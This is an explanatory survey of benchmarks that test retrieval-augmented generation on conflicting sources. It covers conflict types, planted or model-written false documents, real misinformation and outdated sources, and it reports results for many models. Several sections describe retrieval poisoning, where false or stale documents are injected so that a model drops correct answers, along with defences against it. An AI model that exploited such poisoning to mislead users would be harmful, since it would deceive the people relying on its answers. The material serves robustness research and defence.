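# How retrieval-augmented generation is tested on conflicting sources: one correct answer, several viewpoints, and mixed conflicts

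## What is a conflict between retrieved sources, and what should a system do about it?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component looks for documents relevant to a question, and a language model then answers using both those documents and what it learned in training. The search modes of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude work in roughly this way. RAG gives the model access to information newer than its training data and gives the reader pages to check the answer against. However, the documents often contradict each other. Researchers have built benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with a fixed method of scoring, to find out how models respond when that happens.

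### From question to cited answer

The name "retrieval-augmented generation" comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their system had a retriever and a generator. The retriever turned the question and each of 21 million Wikipedia passages, about 100 words long, into vectors (lists of numbers). It then ranked the passages by the inner product of each passage's vector with the question's, which tends to be large when a passage is relevant. The generator, an ordinary language model, read the question joined to the best passages and produced an answer. Lewis and colleagues called the knowledge stored in the generator's weights its parametric memory, usually shortened to "memory".

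Current products search the live web instead of a fixed copy of Wikipedia. According to Google's documentation for its Gemini models, the model first determines whether a search would improve its answer to a user's question. If so, it writes and runs one or more search queries, reads the results, and composes a reply with citations attached to particular stretches of text. In the documentation's example, a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football championship. The model searches for "UEFA Euro 2024 winner" and answers that Spain beat England 2-1, with a link to an Al Jazeera page on the first sentence and a link to UEFA's site on the second.

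After the search, a system chooses which part of each page the model reads, and this choice can make sources seem to conflict. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* when they built their benchmark, CONFLICTS, mostly from the top ten Google results for each question. For the query "When did Toyota first come?", Google's short snippets gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, but the full articles showed that the dates belong to different company divisions and car releases. The team therefore downloaded the full pages, cut each into overlapping windows of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) and kept the window that best matched the query. The model's prompt held the question and, for each result, the web address, title, snippet, selected window and, where known, publication date. The instructions were to answer only from the results and to cite them sentence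 by sentence.

### Conflict between sources and conflict with memory

Two of the Toyota snippets contradict each other, at least on the surface. This is a conflict between sources, where two or more documents give different answers to the same question. In a conflict with memory, a document contradicts the answer the model would have given without retrieval. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, a survey by Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), calls these inter-context and context-memory conflict. It adds intra-memory conflict, where a model gives different answers to rewordings of one question.

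The distinction is hard to maintain in an experiment because a correct answer does not prove that the model took it from its sources. Suppose two pages give different release dates for a television series and the model picks the right one. It may have weighed the pages, or it may have learned the date in training and gone with whichever page matched. On one standard test, the original retrieval-augmented generation system, built by Lewis and colleagues, answered 11.8% of questions correctly when no retrieved passage contained the answer, though some of those successes may have come from indirect clues in the passages.

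Whether a model keeps its memorised answer depends partly on what else is in the prompt. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CONFLICTBANK*, gave models text that contradicted answers they already had right. They measured a memorisation ratio, which is the share of cases where the model kept its original answer, out of all cases where it either kept that answer or switched to the contradicting one. When the contradicting text was alone in the prompt, the ratio was below 50% for all twelve models. When they added a second text that agreed with the model's memory, the average ratios rose to between 60% and 77%. Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, found the same pattern, and noted that models accept a lone contradicting text only if it is coherent and convincing. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Tug-of-War between Knowledge*, also found that models prefer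 text that matches their memory, and that they tend to choose whichever answer appears more often.

Newer models still show some of this. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put a false sentence before each of 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models answered from memory before seeing the sentence, the figures fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. Part of that drop could come from reluctance to reverse an answer already given in the conversation, rather than from trust in memory. In this second condition, the models gave up well-known facts less often than obscure ones. Llama 4 Maverick followed the false sentence on 84.6% of questions about little-known subjects and 53.8% of those about popular ones. The same model could therefore score quite differently on a benchmark of famous facts than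 on one of obscure facts.

For this reason, a test of conflict between sources also has to control for memory. Xu and colleagues point out that what conflicts with memory varies from model to model, so testers should choose questions to fit what each model knows. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Abundance Conceals Weakness*, first ask each question without documents and record the answer. They then show the model two contradictory sources in different languages, and analyse the cases where memory supports one source separately from those where memory is wrong or empty.

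A more drastic option is to make memory useless. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) replaced the people, companies, numbers and dates in 100 Wikipedia passages with invented ones, keeping the logic of each passage intact. The test measures how much familiarity helps a model read a single document, so it includes no conflicting sources. All nine models did worse on reasoning questions whose answers changed with the replacements, with drops of up to 15.7 points on one class of question. They rarely gave the real-world answer by mistake, though, so memory helps in a subtler way than recall. Invented facts therefore remove one confounder but make the reading task harder.

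A document's publisher can also affect a model's answer. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) used invented sources so that the reputations of real outlets could not influence the results. Models preferred some types of source to others, but repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse that preference. A test of whether a model recognises reliable sources therefore has to account for how many documents support each side.

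### Five conflict types and the response each calls for

A tester who has controlled for memory must still decide what the right response is. Cattan and colleagues tie it to the conflict type, meaning the reason the sources differ. For each type, they define an expected behaviour, a form of response meant to approximate what a person would typically do. They sort queries into five categories, the first of which covers sources that agree.

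| Conflict type | Example query | What the retrieved pages contain | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? | 10 April 1912; April 1912 | Give one clear answer, without alternatives or expressions of doubt |
| Complementary information | Is public transportation faster than driving in cities? | Bus lanes can make the bus faster; US drivers get to work in half the time | Combine the partial answers, without presenting them as a debate |
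| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | Is fasting beneficial for individuals with diabetes? | Small studies found weight loss and lower insulin needs; another page advises diabetics against it | Report the disagreement and summarise the positions neutrally |
| Outdated information | How many countries have recognized same-sex marriage? | 35; 37; 38 | Prefer the most recent information; mentioning older figures is optional |
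| Misinformation | When did season 5 of Prison Break come out? | 4 April 2017; 30 May 2017 | Disregard the inaccurate source and answer from reliable ones |

The "no conflict" label allows for differences in detail, so "April 1912" and "10 April 1912" count as the same answer. Another page in the Titanic results mentions 11 April, the day the ship anchored at Queenstown in Ireland, but this isn't a conflict because it answers a different question. The "misinformation" label covers ordinary mistakes as well as deliberate deception. In the Prison Break example, the wrong date, 30 May 2017, is the day the season ended.

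The hardest distinction is between complementary and opposed answers. Cattan and colleagues asked their annotators whether one person could plausibly agree with all of the answers at once. A person can believe that the bus beats the car in one city and loses to it in another, or that "CI" in a police context stands for both "confidential informant" and "circle inspector", but can't consistently believe that humans are both fundamentally good and fundamentally evil. The fasting query is less clear-cut than its place in the table suggests, since a doctor might think that fasting helps some diabetic patients and endangers others, which would make the answers complementary. Cattan and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between some categories are subtle, and they had two annotators label each query independently before a third reviewed the result.

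Outdated pages, false pages and opposed opinions all fail the agreement test, so to tell these last three types apart the annotator has to work out why the answers are incompatible. The opinions category includes questions beyond matters of taste, such as whether paracetamol works better than a placebo and where the hot dog came from. Those questions may have a true answer, but the retrieved sources do not agree on it.

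An answer can contain the correct fact and still fail, because expected behaviour concerns the form of the response. One model reply to the Prison Break query stated that season 5 premiered on 4 April 2017 and then that it "was released on May 30, 2017", with a citation for each. The sources support both statements, but the reply leaves the reader with two dates. For a query about how many people had been on the International Space Station, a reply that presented "258" and "over 260" as rival counts failed. The reply that passed gave 279 as of March 2024 and presented 258 as an older figure from May 2022. For the hot dog query, a reply that covered only the Chicago-style version failed, while one that described the competing claims of Frankfurt and Vienna passed.

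These expected behaviours are choices by the benchmark's designers, and others could choose differently. When a question is underspecified, a helpful person might ask "which city?" instead of listing the possibilities, and other researchers have built systems that ask such questions. Cattan and colleagues knew of that work but chose a combined answer because they wanted one approach for every type of conflict. A system that asked the user to clarify would not match the behaviour they expect, though asking seems reasonable.

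### How other researchers divide the field

Su and colleagues distinguish three causes of conflict: misinformation, temporal change and semantic divergence, where one word or name refers to different things. They have no category for opinion. *ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides conflicts between documents into factual, temporal and opinion conflicts, with no obvious category for complementary answers. Its opening example is a query about vitamin D, for which a search may return a 2010 guideline of 400 IU a day and a 2020 guideline of 600 to 800 IU.

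*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed division, with six types of conflict in its dataset, ContextConflict. Misinformation, temporal and inferential conflicts have one correct answer, which the model must find. Inferential conflicts arise when the reasoning in one source leads to a wrong conclusion. Perspective, ambiguity and granularity conflicts call for a balanced summary. For perspective conflicts, the summary should set out every stance without favouring any. For ambiguity conflicts, it should point out that two things share a name and cover both.

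The schemes largely agree about false and outdated sources but disagree about sources that differ in level of detail. Suppose one medical source names a broad syndrome and another names the specific pathogen behind it, and both are right. Yang and colleagues count this as a granularity conflict and want a response that covers both levels and explains that they are compatible. Cattan and colleagues don't treat differences in granularity as a conflict and want one direct answer. The same response could do well on one benchmark and badly on the other, so scores for "conflict handling" from different benchmarks are not directly comparable.

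### Why one rule does not suit every type

Most earlier benchmarks fixed the type of conflict in advance. Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observe in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* that research on conflicts between sources has largely studied one cause at a time. Some researchers collected debatable questions and prompted the model to point out the disagreement. Others assumed a single correct answer or looked only for the most recent one. Each rule makes sense for the questions its designers picked, but real users do not label their questions by conflict type.

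The rule "trust the newest page" works well for the number of countries that recognise same-sex marriage, because the older counts were once right but are now out of date. For a question about fasting and diabetes, the same rule returns the view of whoever published last. The answer could switch from yes to no when a new article appeared, even if the medical evidence had not changed, and the reader would not learn that there was a dispute.

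Wang and colleagues found that their system answered fewer questions correctly when it applied one rule to every conflict. The system normally identifies the type of a conflict and then applies a matching strategy. When they removed the identification step, it still detected conflicts but treated them all as factual and looked for the most credible source. Correct answers fell from 71.4% to 63.5% on a set of 500 questions. They had made that set by prompting GPT-4o to insert conflicts of known types, so the drop may be larger or smaller with ordinary search results.

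## When one answer is correct, how are systems tested on false sources?

Many questions have a single correct answer, such as who won a competition or when a song came out. A good system gives that answer even when one of the retrieved pages is wrong. To test for this, researchers need sources that contradict a known answer. Some alter real documents, some have a language model write false ones, and others collect contradictions that people have published. The choice affects how hard the test is and what a low score means.

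### Altering a real document

The simplest method is to replace the correct answer in a document with another name of the same kind. In *Why So Gullible?*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023) might change "Michael Jordan" to "Kobe Bryant", for example, and leave the rest of the text alone. They gave GPT-3.5 five documents per question and varied the share of altered documents. The model answered 36.8% of questions correctly with no documents and 53.2% with unaltered ones. When 35% of the documents were altered, it answered only 24.2% correctly, which is worse than with no documents. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, but researchers still use this design.

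Swapping answers leaves the questions and nearly every word of the documents the same, so the drop in the score must come from the false answers. However, the altered text may stop making sense. If a page now says that Kobe Bryant won six titles with the Chicago Bulls, its other details reveal the change.

Hong and colleagues also trained a small classifier to spot altered documents. When they altered a quarter of the documents, 96% of those the classifier flagged had been altered, compared with 32% for GPT-3.5 prompted to do the same job. The classifier may have learned to recognise traces of the swapping rather than false statements in general. Hong and colleagues thought swapped documents were not realistic enough, so they released a second dataset, MacNoise, in which GPT-4 wrote the contradictory documents.

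### Having a model write the false evidence

A model can write a whole passage around a wrong answer so that the details fit. *Attacking Open-domain Question Answering by Injecting Misinformation* (2021), an early paper on the danger of false documents, came with the ContraQA dataset. The largest collection is CONFLICTBANK, the benchmark by Su and colleagues that measured how often models keep a memorised answer.

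Su and colleagues started with facts from Wikidata, a public database, such as "Anne Hathaway received a Primetime Emmy Award". They replaced one entity in each fact to make a false claim, here that she received the Hugo Award, a science fiction prize. Llama 3 70B then wrote supporting evidence in the style of Wikipedia, a book or a news report. The news report about Hathaway describes an invented debut novel, "Stellar Echoes", and quotes her on how it felt to write it. The team deleted the model's refusals and used automatic classifiers to check that each remaining text supported its claim and contradicted the true evidence.

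This process produced 7,453,853 pairs of claims and evidence. Only about 1.88 million simulate misinformation, 1.99 million are true, and the rest simulate changes over time or people who share a name.

Su and colleagues also tested whether the order of the texts matters. Given one true and one false text, Llama 2 70B kept its original answer 93% of the time when the true text was closest to the question, and 39% when the false text was. A test that always put the false text last would therefore make this model look far more easily misled than one that always put it first.

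A less obvious problem with model-written evidence is that it may be true. In *ECON*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3 70B invent alternative answers to existing questions and write a text supporting each. People then checked 200 pairs of texts and found that the automatic label, "conflicting" or "non-conflicting", was right for 92% of them. Most of the errors came from ambiguous questions such as "who was the president of the United States?", where two names can both be correct for different dates. A model that correctly accepts both texts on such a question is marked wrong.

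Cheng and colleagues asked models whether two texts contradicted each other. On sentence-length texts, GPT-4 was right 92% of the time when it reported a conflict, but it found only 66% of the conflicts. It did better when one text was a lightly edited copy of the other (80%) than when a model had written the two separately (69%). This suggests that contradictions are easier to notice in tests that pair a document with an altered copy than they would be on the web. When models were asked to answer a question instead, Claude 3 Sonnet picked one side without giving a reason 23.7% of the time, and the smaller Claude 3 Haiku did so 38.1% of the time.

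### Collecting contradictions that already exist

In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) measured how often ordinary searches return contradictory answers. To build their dataset, QACC, they took about 1,500 questions that earlier annotators had judged unambiguous, searched Google for each one, and kept up to ten result snippets per question. Paid annotators then recorded every answer they could find in the snippets. About 25% of the questions had more than one answer.

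The share of questions with a real contradiction is probably lower than the 25% that Liu and colleagues report, though it's hard to say by how much. They counted a conflict whenever two snippets, each read alone, led to different answers, which they say is looser than a strict contradiction. One annotator judged each question. When one of the researchers rechecked 50 of them, agreement on whether there was a conflict was only fairly good (a kappa of 0.615, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

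The annotators also picked the answer they thought correct and gave their reasons. They most often chose the answer supported by the most snippets. They also relied on how trustworthy the website seemed and on their own common sense, and less often on how recent the page was. Liu and colleagues used these choices as the gold answers. If most pages repeat a mistake, the gold answer may well repeat it too, and a model that only counts pages will then be scored as correct.

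All three models did worse on questions with conflicts. GPT-4o-mini matched the gold answer exactly on 42.5% of them, against 54.1% of the others, and Claude 3 Sonnet on 35.8% against 53.1%. Part of the gap may arise because questions on which websites disagree are harder in other ways. Tests that swap documents avoid this problem because they use the same question with and without the false answer. An instruction to go with the majority slightly raised Claude's score on the questions with conflicts but lowered GPT-4o-mini's.

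### When the sources give no way to choose

A careful reader can't always work out which answer is right, even for a plain fact, although QACC assumes they can. Hou, Pascale and colleagues (2024) built *WikiContradict* from the tags that Wikipedia's editors put on articles that contradict themselves or each other. They checked 261 tags, confirmed 130 and wrote 253 questions, each with two contradictory passages. In one example, three monks know the secret recipe for the liqueur Chartreuse according to the first passage, and two according to the second. Both passages come from Wikipedia, so neither deserves more trust, and nothing in them shows which number is right.

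About a third of the contradictions (36%) take some reasoning to find. For example, one passage says how many people survived the sinking of the *Lusitania*. The other says that 1,195 of the 1,959 people on board died, so the reader has to subtract to see that the numbers disagree.

Hou and colleagues count a reply as correct if it gives both answers and shows that they contradict each other, without ranking one above the other. A reply with only one answer is partly correct. A reply that merges the two, as if both could be true at once, is incorrect.

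*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) has a similar set of 1,500 questions whose documents contradict each other, and again the model should report the conflict. *Thomson* (2026) uses this set because finding contradictions in retrieved material is also part of legal practice. According to *aiXamine* (2025), the expected output is a word such as "conflict". *HalluLens* (2025) adds that a program matches the output against the expected answer, so a good explanation that uses different words could be marked wrong.

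Suppose that the question about the monks appeared in all three tests, and that QACC's annotators had settled on "two". The same replies would get quite different marks:

| Reply | QACC (exact match) | WikiContradict | FaithEval, contradictory documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Two" | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
| "There is a conflict: one passage says two, the other three" | Wrong | Correct | Correct |
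| "Two or three, both are possible" | Wrong | Incorrect | Wrong |
| "I don't know" | Wrong | Incorrect | Wrong |

Fact-checking tests differ in the same way. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (Zeng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compares its dataset, RAGuard, with an older one, AVeriTeC. When some evidence supports a claim and some contradicts it, the right response in AVeriTeC is to give no definite verdict, while in RAGuard the model must still decide whether the claim is true.

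These rules reflect different assumptions about whether the evidence can settle the question. It's reasonable to expect a choice when the model has ten search results from known websites, or when its answer is marked against a professional fact-checker's verdict. When two passages are equally trusted, the model can only choose by guessing, and the reader cannot tell that it guessed. "I don't know" is honest but omits the useful information that the number is probably two or three. Reporting both seems best in that case, but a model that did so every time would fail QACC.

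FaithEval also contains a set where the document contradicts common knowledge and the model gets credit for answering as the document does, so a model that resists false sources would lose marks. Across the whole benchmark, Ming and colleagues found that larger models were not necessarily more faithful to the documents, which is not entirely a drawback if the documents may contain misinformation.

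Models from 2024 rarely reported contradictions without being asked. On 48 of the WikiContradict questions, GPT-4 gave a fully correct reply 6.3% of the time, and 10.4% when the prompt told it to take contradictory information into account. The same instruction raised Llama 3 70B's score from 10.4% to 43.8%. Most of the other replies gave or preferred one answer. But when asked directly whether the passages contradicted each other, GPT-4 found the contradiction and explained it reasonably about 88% of the time.

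That last figure overstates GPT-4's ability to detect conflicts. Hou and colleagues also edited the passages to remove the contradictions and asked again. In only 44% of cases, GPT-4 correctly said that the passages agreed, and it made up a conflict in the rest. A test of detection therefore needs some pairs of sources that agree, or a model can do well by always reporting a conflict.

### Separating resistance from recall

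If a model gives the wrong answer after being given a false document, the document may have caused the error, or the model might have answered wrongly anyway. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) separated these cases by first asking each model 100 questions without documents and keeping those it answered correctly. She then asked those questions again with three passages, of which none, one, two or all three were false. She took the true passages from Wikipedia and generated the false ones with Llama 3.1 8B. She prompted the models to choose the most reliable information if the passages conflicted.

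The override rate is the share of these known questions that the model gets wrong once it has the passages:

override rate = known questions answered wrongly with passages ÷ all known questions

GPT-4o knew 74 of the 100 answers, so each rate is a number of errors divided by 74:

| Passages supplied to GPT-4o | Errors on the 74 known questions | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three true | 28 | 0.378 |
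| Two true, one false | 31 | 0.419 |
| One true, two false | 34 | 0.459 |
| Three false | 42 | 0.568 |

When given three false passages, GPT-4o abandoned a correct answer more than half the time, but it also got 28 questions wrong when given three true ones. The false passages therefore added 14 errors, or about 19% of the known questions. To explain the other 28, Yigit-Sert suggests that the "true" passages, which she selected automatically, contained noise or incomplete evidence. Her questions are about common misconceptions, so some of the Wikipedia passages may also have described the mistaken belief at length. One false passage among three added only three errors, too few to support a conclusion. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar pattern, abandoning correct answers at a rate of 0.417 with three true passages and 0.563 with three false ones.

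A low override rate is not always good, because a model that ignored every document would score zero but would also miss every correction to its errors. The rate also leaves out questions the model can't answer from memory, which are the main reason to use retrieval. For those questions, the model has to evaluate the sources by their content and origin.

### Long answers

Unlike a short answer, a reply of several paragraphs can mix true and false statements. Eletter, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MIRAGE* on four sets of questions that call for long answers, including requests for biographies. They gave each model 20 web passages. GPT-4o-mini had made false versions of these passages by changing as little as possible. Some versions changed a single fact, such as a year, and others reversed a statement, for example from "was not convicted" to "was convicted". Others kept the facts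 but framed them misleadingly, or added invented details, such as a nonexistent committee.

An automatic checker scored each reply by splitting it into claims and looking for evidence for each one. The figures below are averages over the four sets, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | No passages | All true | Half false | All false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.9 | 85.3 | 53.9 | 39.9 |
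| GPT-5-mini | 70.3 | 82.7 | 54.4 | 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.6 | 70.6 | 41.7 | 25.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 69.7 | 82.2 | 45.1 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 69.8 | 72.1 | 46.6 | 30.9 |

When half the passages were false, every model did much worse than it had with no passages at all. GPT-5-mini, the newer of the two OpenAI models, was no more resistant than GPT-4o-mini. Both are small models, so larger ones may do better. But newer models can still be misled. GPT-5.5 nearly always adopted a lone false sentence in Jeripity Venkata's experiment.

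Eletter and colleagues built a defence called MIRAGE, which compares statements from different passages, keeps a set that largely agree, and passes only those to the model. If too many statements contradict each other, or too few websites support them, it discards all the passages and the model answers from memory. With half the passages false, MIRAGE raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 53.9 to 83.4. With all of them false, the score rose from 39.9 to 78.0, which is close to what the model scored with no passages, because the defence had in effect turned retrieval off.

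The method of planting errors probably helped this defence. GPT-4o-mini altered each passage separately, so the false versions often contradict each other as well as the truth. Real rumours spread by copying, so ten pages repeating one rumour would agree with each other. Eletter and colleagues acknowledge that coordinated misinformation could look trustworthy to their system.

### Contradictions that take several steps to find

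Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ReliableRAG* that when a question requires a chain of facts, one false fact can make the later ones wrong. If a page names the wrong director of a film, a system asked where the director was born will look up the wrong person.

A contradiction can also depend on a chain of facts. Lee, Lee and Kim (2025), in *MAGIC*, built 1,080 pairs of texts to test whether models detect contradictions. They started from linked facts in Wikidata, had OpenAI's o3-mini propose contradictions, and removed poor ones by hand. GPT-4o-mini then turned the facts into prose. In one example, the original fact is that the Brazilian state of Tocantins contains the municipality of Novo Jardim. The altered version says that Tocantins borders Mato Grosso, and that Mato Grosso contains Novo Jardim. No sentence directly denies the original fact, so the reader has to realise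 that a municipality can't be in both states.

Lee and colleagues asked five models to find the contradictions and say where they were. A model got credit for detection only if it succeeded in all three attempts. On average, the models detected 64.5% of the contradictions in MAGIC and located 40.5% correctly. For the ECON texts, which mostly contain direct contradictions, the figures were 74.7% and 57.1%. Within MAGIC, contradictions that took several steps of reasoning to find were harder than direct ones. GPT-4o-mini did best, with 83.6% for detection and 55.0% for location, while o1, a model trained to reason at length, scored 68.1% and 49.7%. Lee and colleagues found that o1 often reported no conflict in ambiguous cases.

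Every pair of texts in MAGIC contains a contradiction, so a model that always reported one would get a perfect detection score. The location score is harder to inflate and is probably a better measure of how well a model understood the texts. Even so, it may overstate how well models would do in ordinary use, because the prompt told them to look for contradictions and guided them through the task step by step. In a separate comparison, a plain yes-or-no prompt gave much lower detection scores.

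### Misleading pages from the real world

Zeng and colleagues built RAGuard to test models on misinformation that people had actually posted. They collected 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates from PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, and kept only those with a clear verdict of true or false. They then searched Reddit for posts about each claim. They showed GPT-4 each post, asked it to judge the claim, and labelled the post "misleading" if GPT-4 reached the wrong verdict. Of 16,331 posts, 1,812 got this label, and most of the others were unrelated to the verdict.

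All eight models were most accurate without any posts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 74.5% of claims correctly from memory and 68.6% with five retrieved posts. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 fell from 70.0% to 57.8%, while OpenAI's o4-mini barely changed, from 63.7% to 63.1%. With only misleading posts, all eight scored below the 50% expected from random guessing.

The scores on misleading posts are low partly because Zeng and colleagues selected posts that had fooled a model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash mostly agreed with GPT-4's labels, so the selection doesn't just reflect GPT-4's quirks, but it still favors posts that fool language models. The scores with five retrieved posts are better evidence, but the system could search only Reddit. A model with access to PolitiFact or a newspaper might well have gained from retrieval.

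Some of the posts that mislead the model are not false. In one case, the model treated a post about the start of the COVID pandemic as contradicting a claim about 2010. In another, it took a user's opinion for a fact. Four people judged a sample of 64 cases. The two who knew little about politics did better with the posts than without them, and the two experts did well either way. The group is very small, but the result suggests that careful people can read these posts without being misled.

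### Are planted errors a fair test?

Zeng and colleagues object to planted errors because real misinformation is subtler. If a tester changes a film's box-office takings, a person who doesn't know the right number will believe the wrong one too. A model that fails such a test may lack knowledge rather than judgement. The document also lacks the clues that readers normally use, such as a dubious website or an angry tone, so a planted error can be harder to catch than a real one, even if its wording is cruder.

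Liu and colleagues have some evidence that natural conflicts and swapped documents differ in practice. They trained Phi-3 to pick out "perturbed" passages before answering, a method Hong and colleagues had designed for swapped documents. The model then scored 38.2% on QACC's natural conflicts, compared with 44.4% after ordinary training. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to the difference between natural conflicts and swapped names. But when they trained Phi-3 to explain its answers to QACC questions, it improved on both kinds of conflict. So at least some of what a model learns from natural conflicts carries over to swapped documents.

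Researchers usually defend planted errors by saying that natural ones are too rare. Cattan and colleagues found only five cases of misinformation when they built CONFLICTS from real search results. QACC shows that disagreement is common, but it is much harder to find a false page together with reliable proof that it is false. WikiContradict has real contradictions, but no record of which passage is right. RAGuard has both misleading posts and professional verdicts, because political claims attract plenty of each. However, it covers only one subject and one website.

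Planted errors are better for testing what happens as the number of false documents grows, since nothing else changes. Researchers can't use them to measure how often false pages mislead a system in everyday use. That would require ordinary questions, the full range of pages that a search engine returns, and an independent check of every answer. QACC comes closest, but its gold answers come from annotators who saw the same search results as the models.

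## When the correct answer has changed, how are systems tested on outdated sources?

An outdated source gives an answer that used to be correct. For four decades, US courts deferred to federal agencies under a Supreme Court decision known as *Chevron*, which the Court overruled in 2024. A legal guide from 2020 still describes the old rule.

Outdated pages mostly lack the clues that help a reader reject a false page. They may come from a court or a medical society. Their details fit together because nobody has altered them. Many other pages may agree with them, since the old answer had years to spread. Often nothing in the text shows that it is out of date, because the author couldn't know what would happen later.

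The old answer can also come from the model's memory, which gives testers another reason to control for memory. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) studied cases where small open models preferred the previous holder of an office although they had also learned the new holder's name. Adding a date to the question ("As of 2024...") brought out the newer name in 61% to 81% of these cases.

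### Finding facts that have changed

*FreshLLMs* (2023) introduced FreshQA, an early set of 600 questions, some about fast-changing facts and some based on a false premise. It also introduced FreshPrompt, which puts Google results into the model's prompt. FreshPrompt improved the answers, and the number and order of the search results affected how many answers were correct. People had to maintain the questions by hand, which kept the set small. FreshQA also doesn't include earlier answers, so a tester can't easily tell outdated answers from other wrong answers.

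*HOH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) finds outdated answers automatically by comparing monthly copies of Wikipedia. Between July and August 2024, for example, the article on the basketball player Russell Westbrook changed his team from the Los Angeles Clippers to the Denver Nuggets. A program finds the sentences that differ, and a small language model separates changes of fact from changes of wording. Another model then writes a question with a current and an outdated answer. If the fact changes again, the new answer is added to the record and the old ones are kept. By the November 2024 copy, HOH had 96,124 questions and 219,463 documents.

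Ouyang and colleagues tested three models on 10,000 of the questions. They scored each model by subtracting the percentage of wrong replies from the percentage of correct ones, counting admissions of uncertainty as zero. In the prompt, they gave the current date and the date each passage was last changed, and instructed the model to prefer the most current information. Each model below received one passage with the current answer and a second that was either outdated or related but without an answer.

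| Model | Current + related | Current + outdated, most relevant first | Current + outdated, newest first | Current + outdated, oldest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.1 | 73.0 | 83.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.7 | 50.9 | 55.6 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.3 | 33.9 | 7.8 | 61.5 |

The outdated passage hurt performance far more than the related one, even though the correct answer was in the prompt both times. The results also show strong position bias, the tendency to rely on a source because of its place in the prompt. Both Llama models did best with the newest passage first, while Qwen did best with it last. With the oldest passage first, the 7B Qwen model matched a Llama model ten times its size.

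HOH's outdated passages are earlier versions of the same articles, so they closely resemble the current ones. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that outdated pages on the real web are much more varied. Some Wikipedia edits also correct mistakes, so some "outdated" answers were never true.

*Contradictions in Context* (Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on medical research abstracts from different years. It asked six standard questions about each of 1,476 medicines, such as "Are there any side effects of abacavir?", and took the reference answers from patient information published by Australia's medicines regulator. For each question, the researchers selected up to 20 abstracts from between 1975 and 2025, favouring the most cited. A classifier looked for similar sentences in each pair of abstracts and estimated how likely they were to contradict each other. The models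 then answered from the most similar, the most contradictory or the least contradictory abstracts.

Javadi and colleagues found that contradictions between very similar abstracts made answers less accurate and less consistent, so a search engine that ranks documents by similarity alone offers little protection. It is unclear how much of the damage came from the abstracts' age, because the ranking for the "most similar" condition also gave extra weight to newer abstracts, and the conditions could therefore differ in age as well as in contradiction. The classifier also can't distinguish an outdated finding from a disagreement that exists because the researchers studied different patients or because the question is still open.

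### When an old document overturns a correct answer

For *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 reversals confirmed by official sources: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. One type of medical reversal concerns beta-blockers, which doctors once prescribed routinely after a heart attack even if the heart still pumped normally. Each item has a question, a current answer, an old answer and a short document supporting each answer. The two documents share a format but differ in what they recommend and whether the recommendation still applies.

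Their poisoning rate, P, is the share of questions that the model answers correctly from memory but gets wrong after seeing one outdated document. Yigit-Sert's override rate is calculated the same way, except that the model sees three passages instead.

GPT-5.5 answered 83 medical questions correctly by itself. When given an outdated document, it got 74 of them wrong, so P = 74 ÷ 83 = 0.89. It did much better in the other three areas, where it got 12 of 46 such questions wrong in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy, though these samples are small.

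The wording of the prompt makes a large difference. A neutral prompt presented the document only as a line giving its year and recommendation. On the medical questions, this prompt changed 30% of Llama 3.1 8B's correct answers to wrong ones, and 37% of Qwen2.5-7B's. When Ahmed and colleagues told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. For each model, the instruction made 19 more answers wrong and corrected none.

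The higher rates are partly due to the models following the prompt's instructions. They still matter in practice because many RAG prompts, including the one in CONFLICTS, contain a similar instruction. The rates under neutral prompts are better evidence of the models' own judgement, and they are worryingly high.

With the instruction in place, P ranged from 17% to 91% across four open models and the four subject areas. Llama 3.1 70B produced both extremes, 17% in software and 91% in medicine, so a single average for a model would hide large differences between subjects. The prompts also misleadingly labelled the outdated document "most current", but in a separate test on the two smaller models, the label had no detectable effect once the models had been told to follow the document.

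Current documents worked very well under the same instruction. In medicine, they corrected 97% to 100% of the answers that six open models had got wrong from memory, without overturning any correct ones. Retrieval is useful because the models readily accept documents, but for the same reason outdated documents can mislead them.

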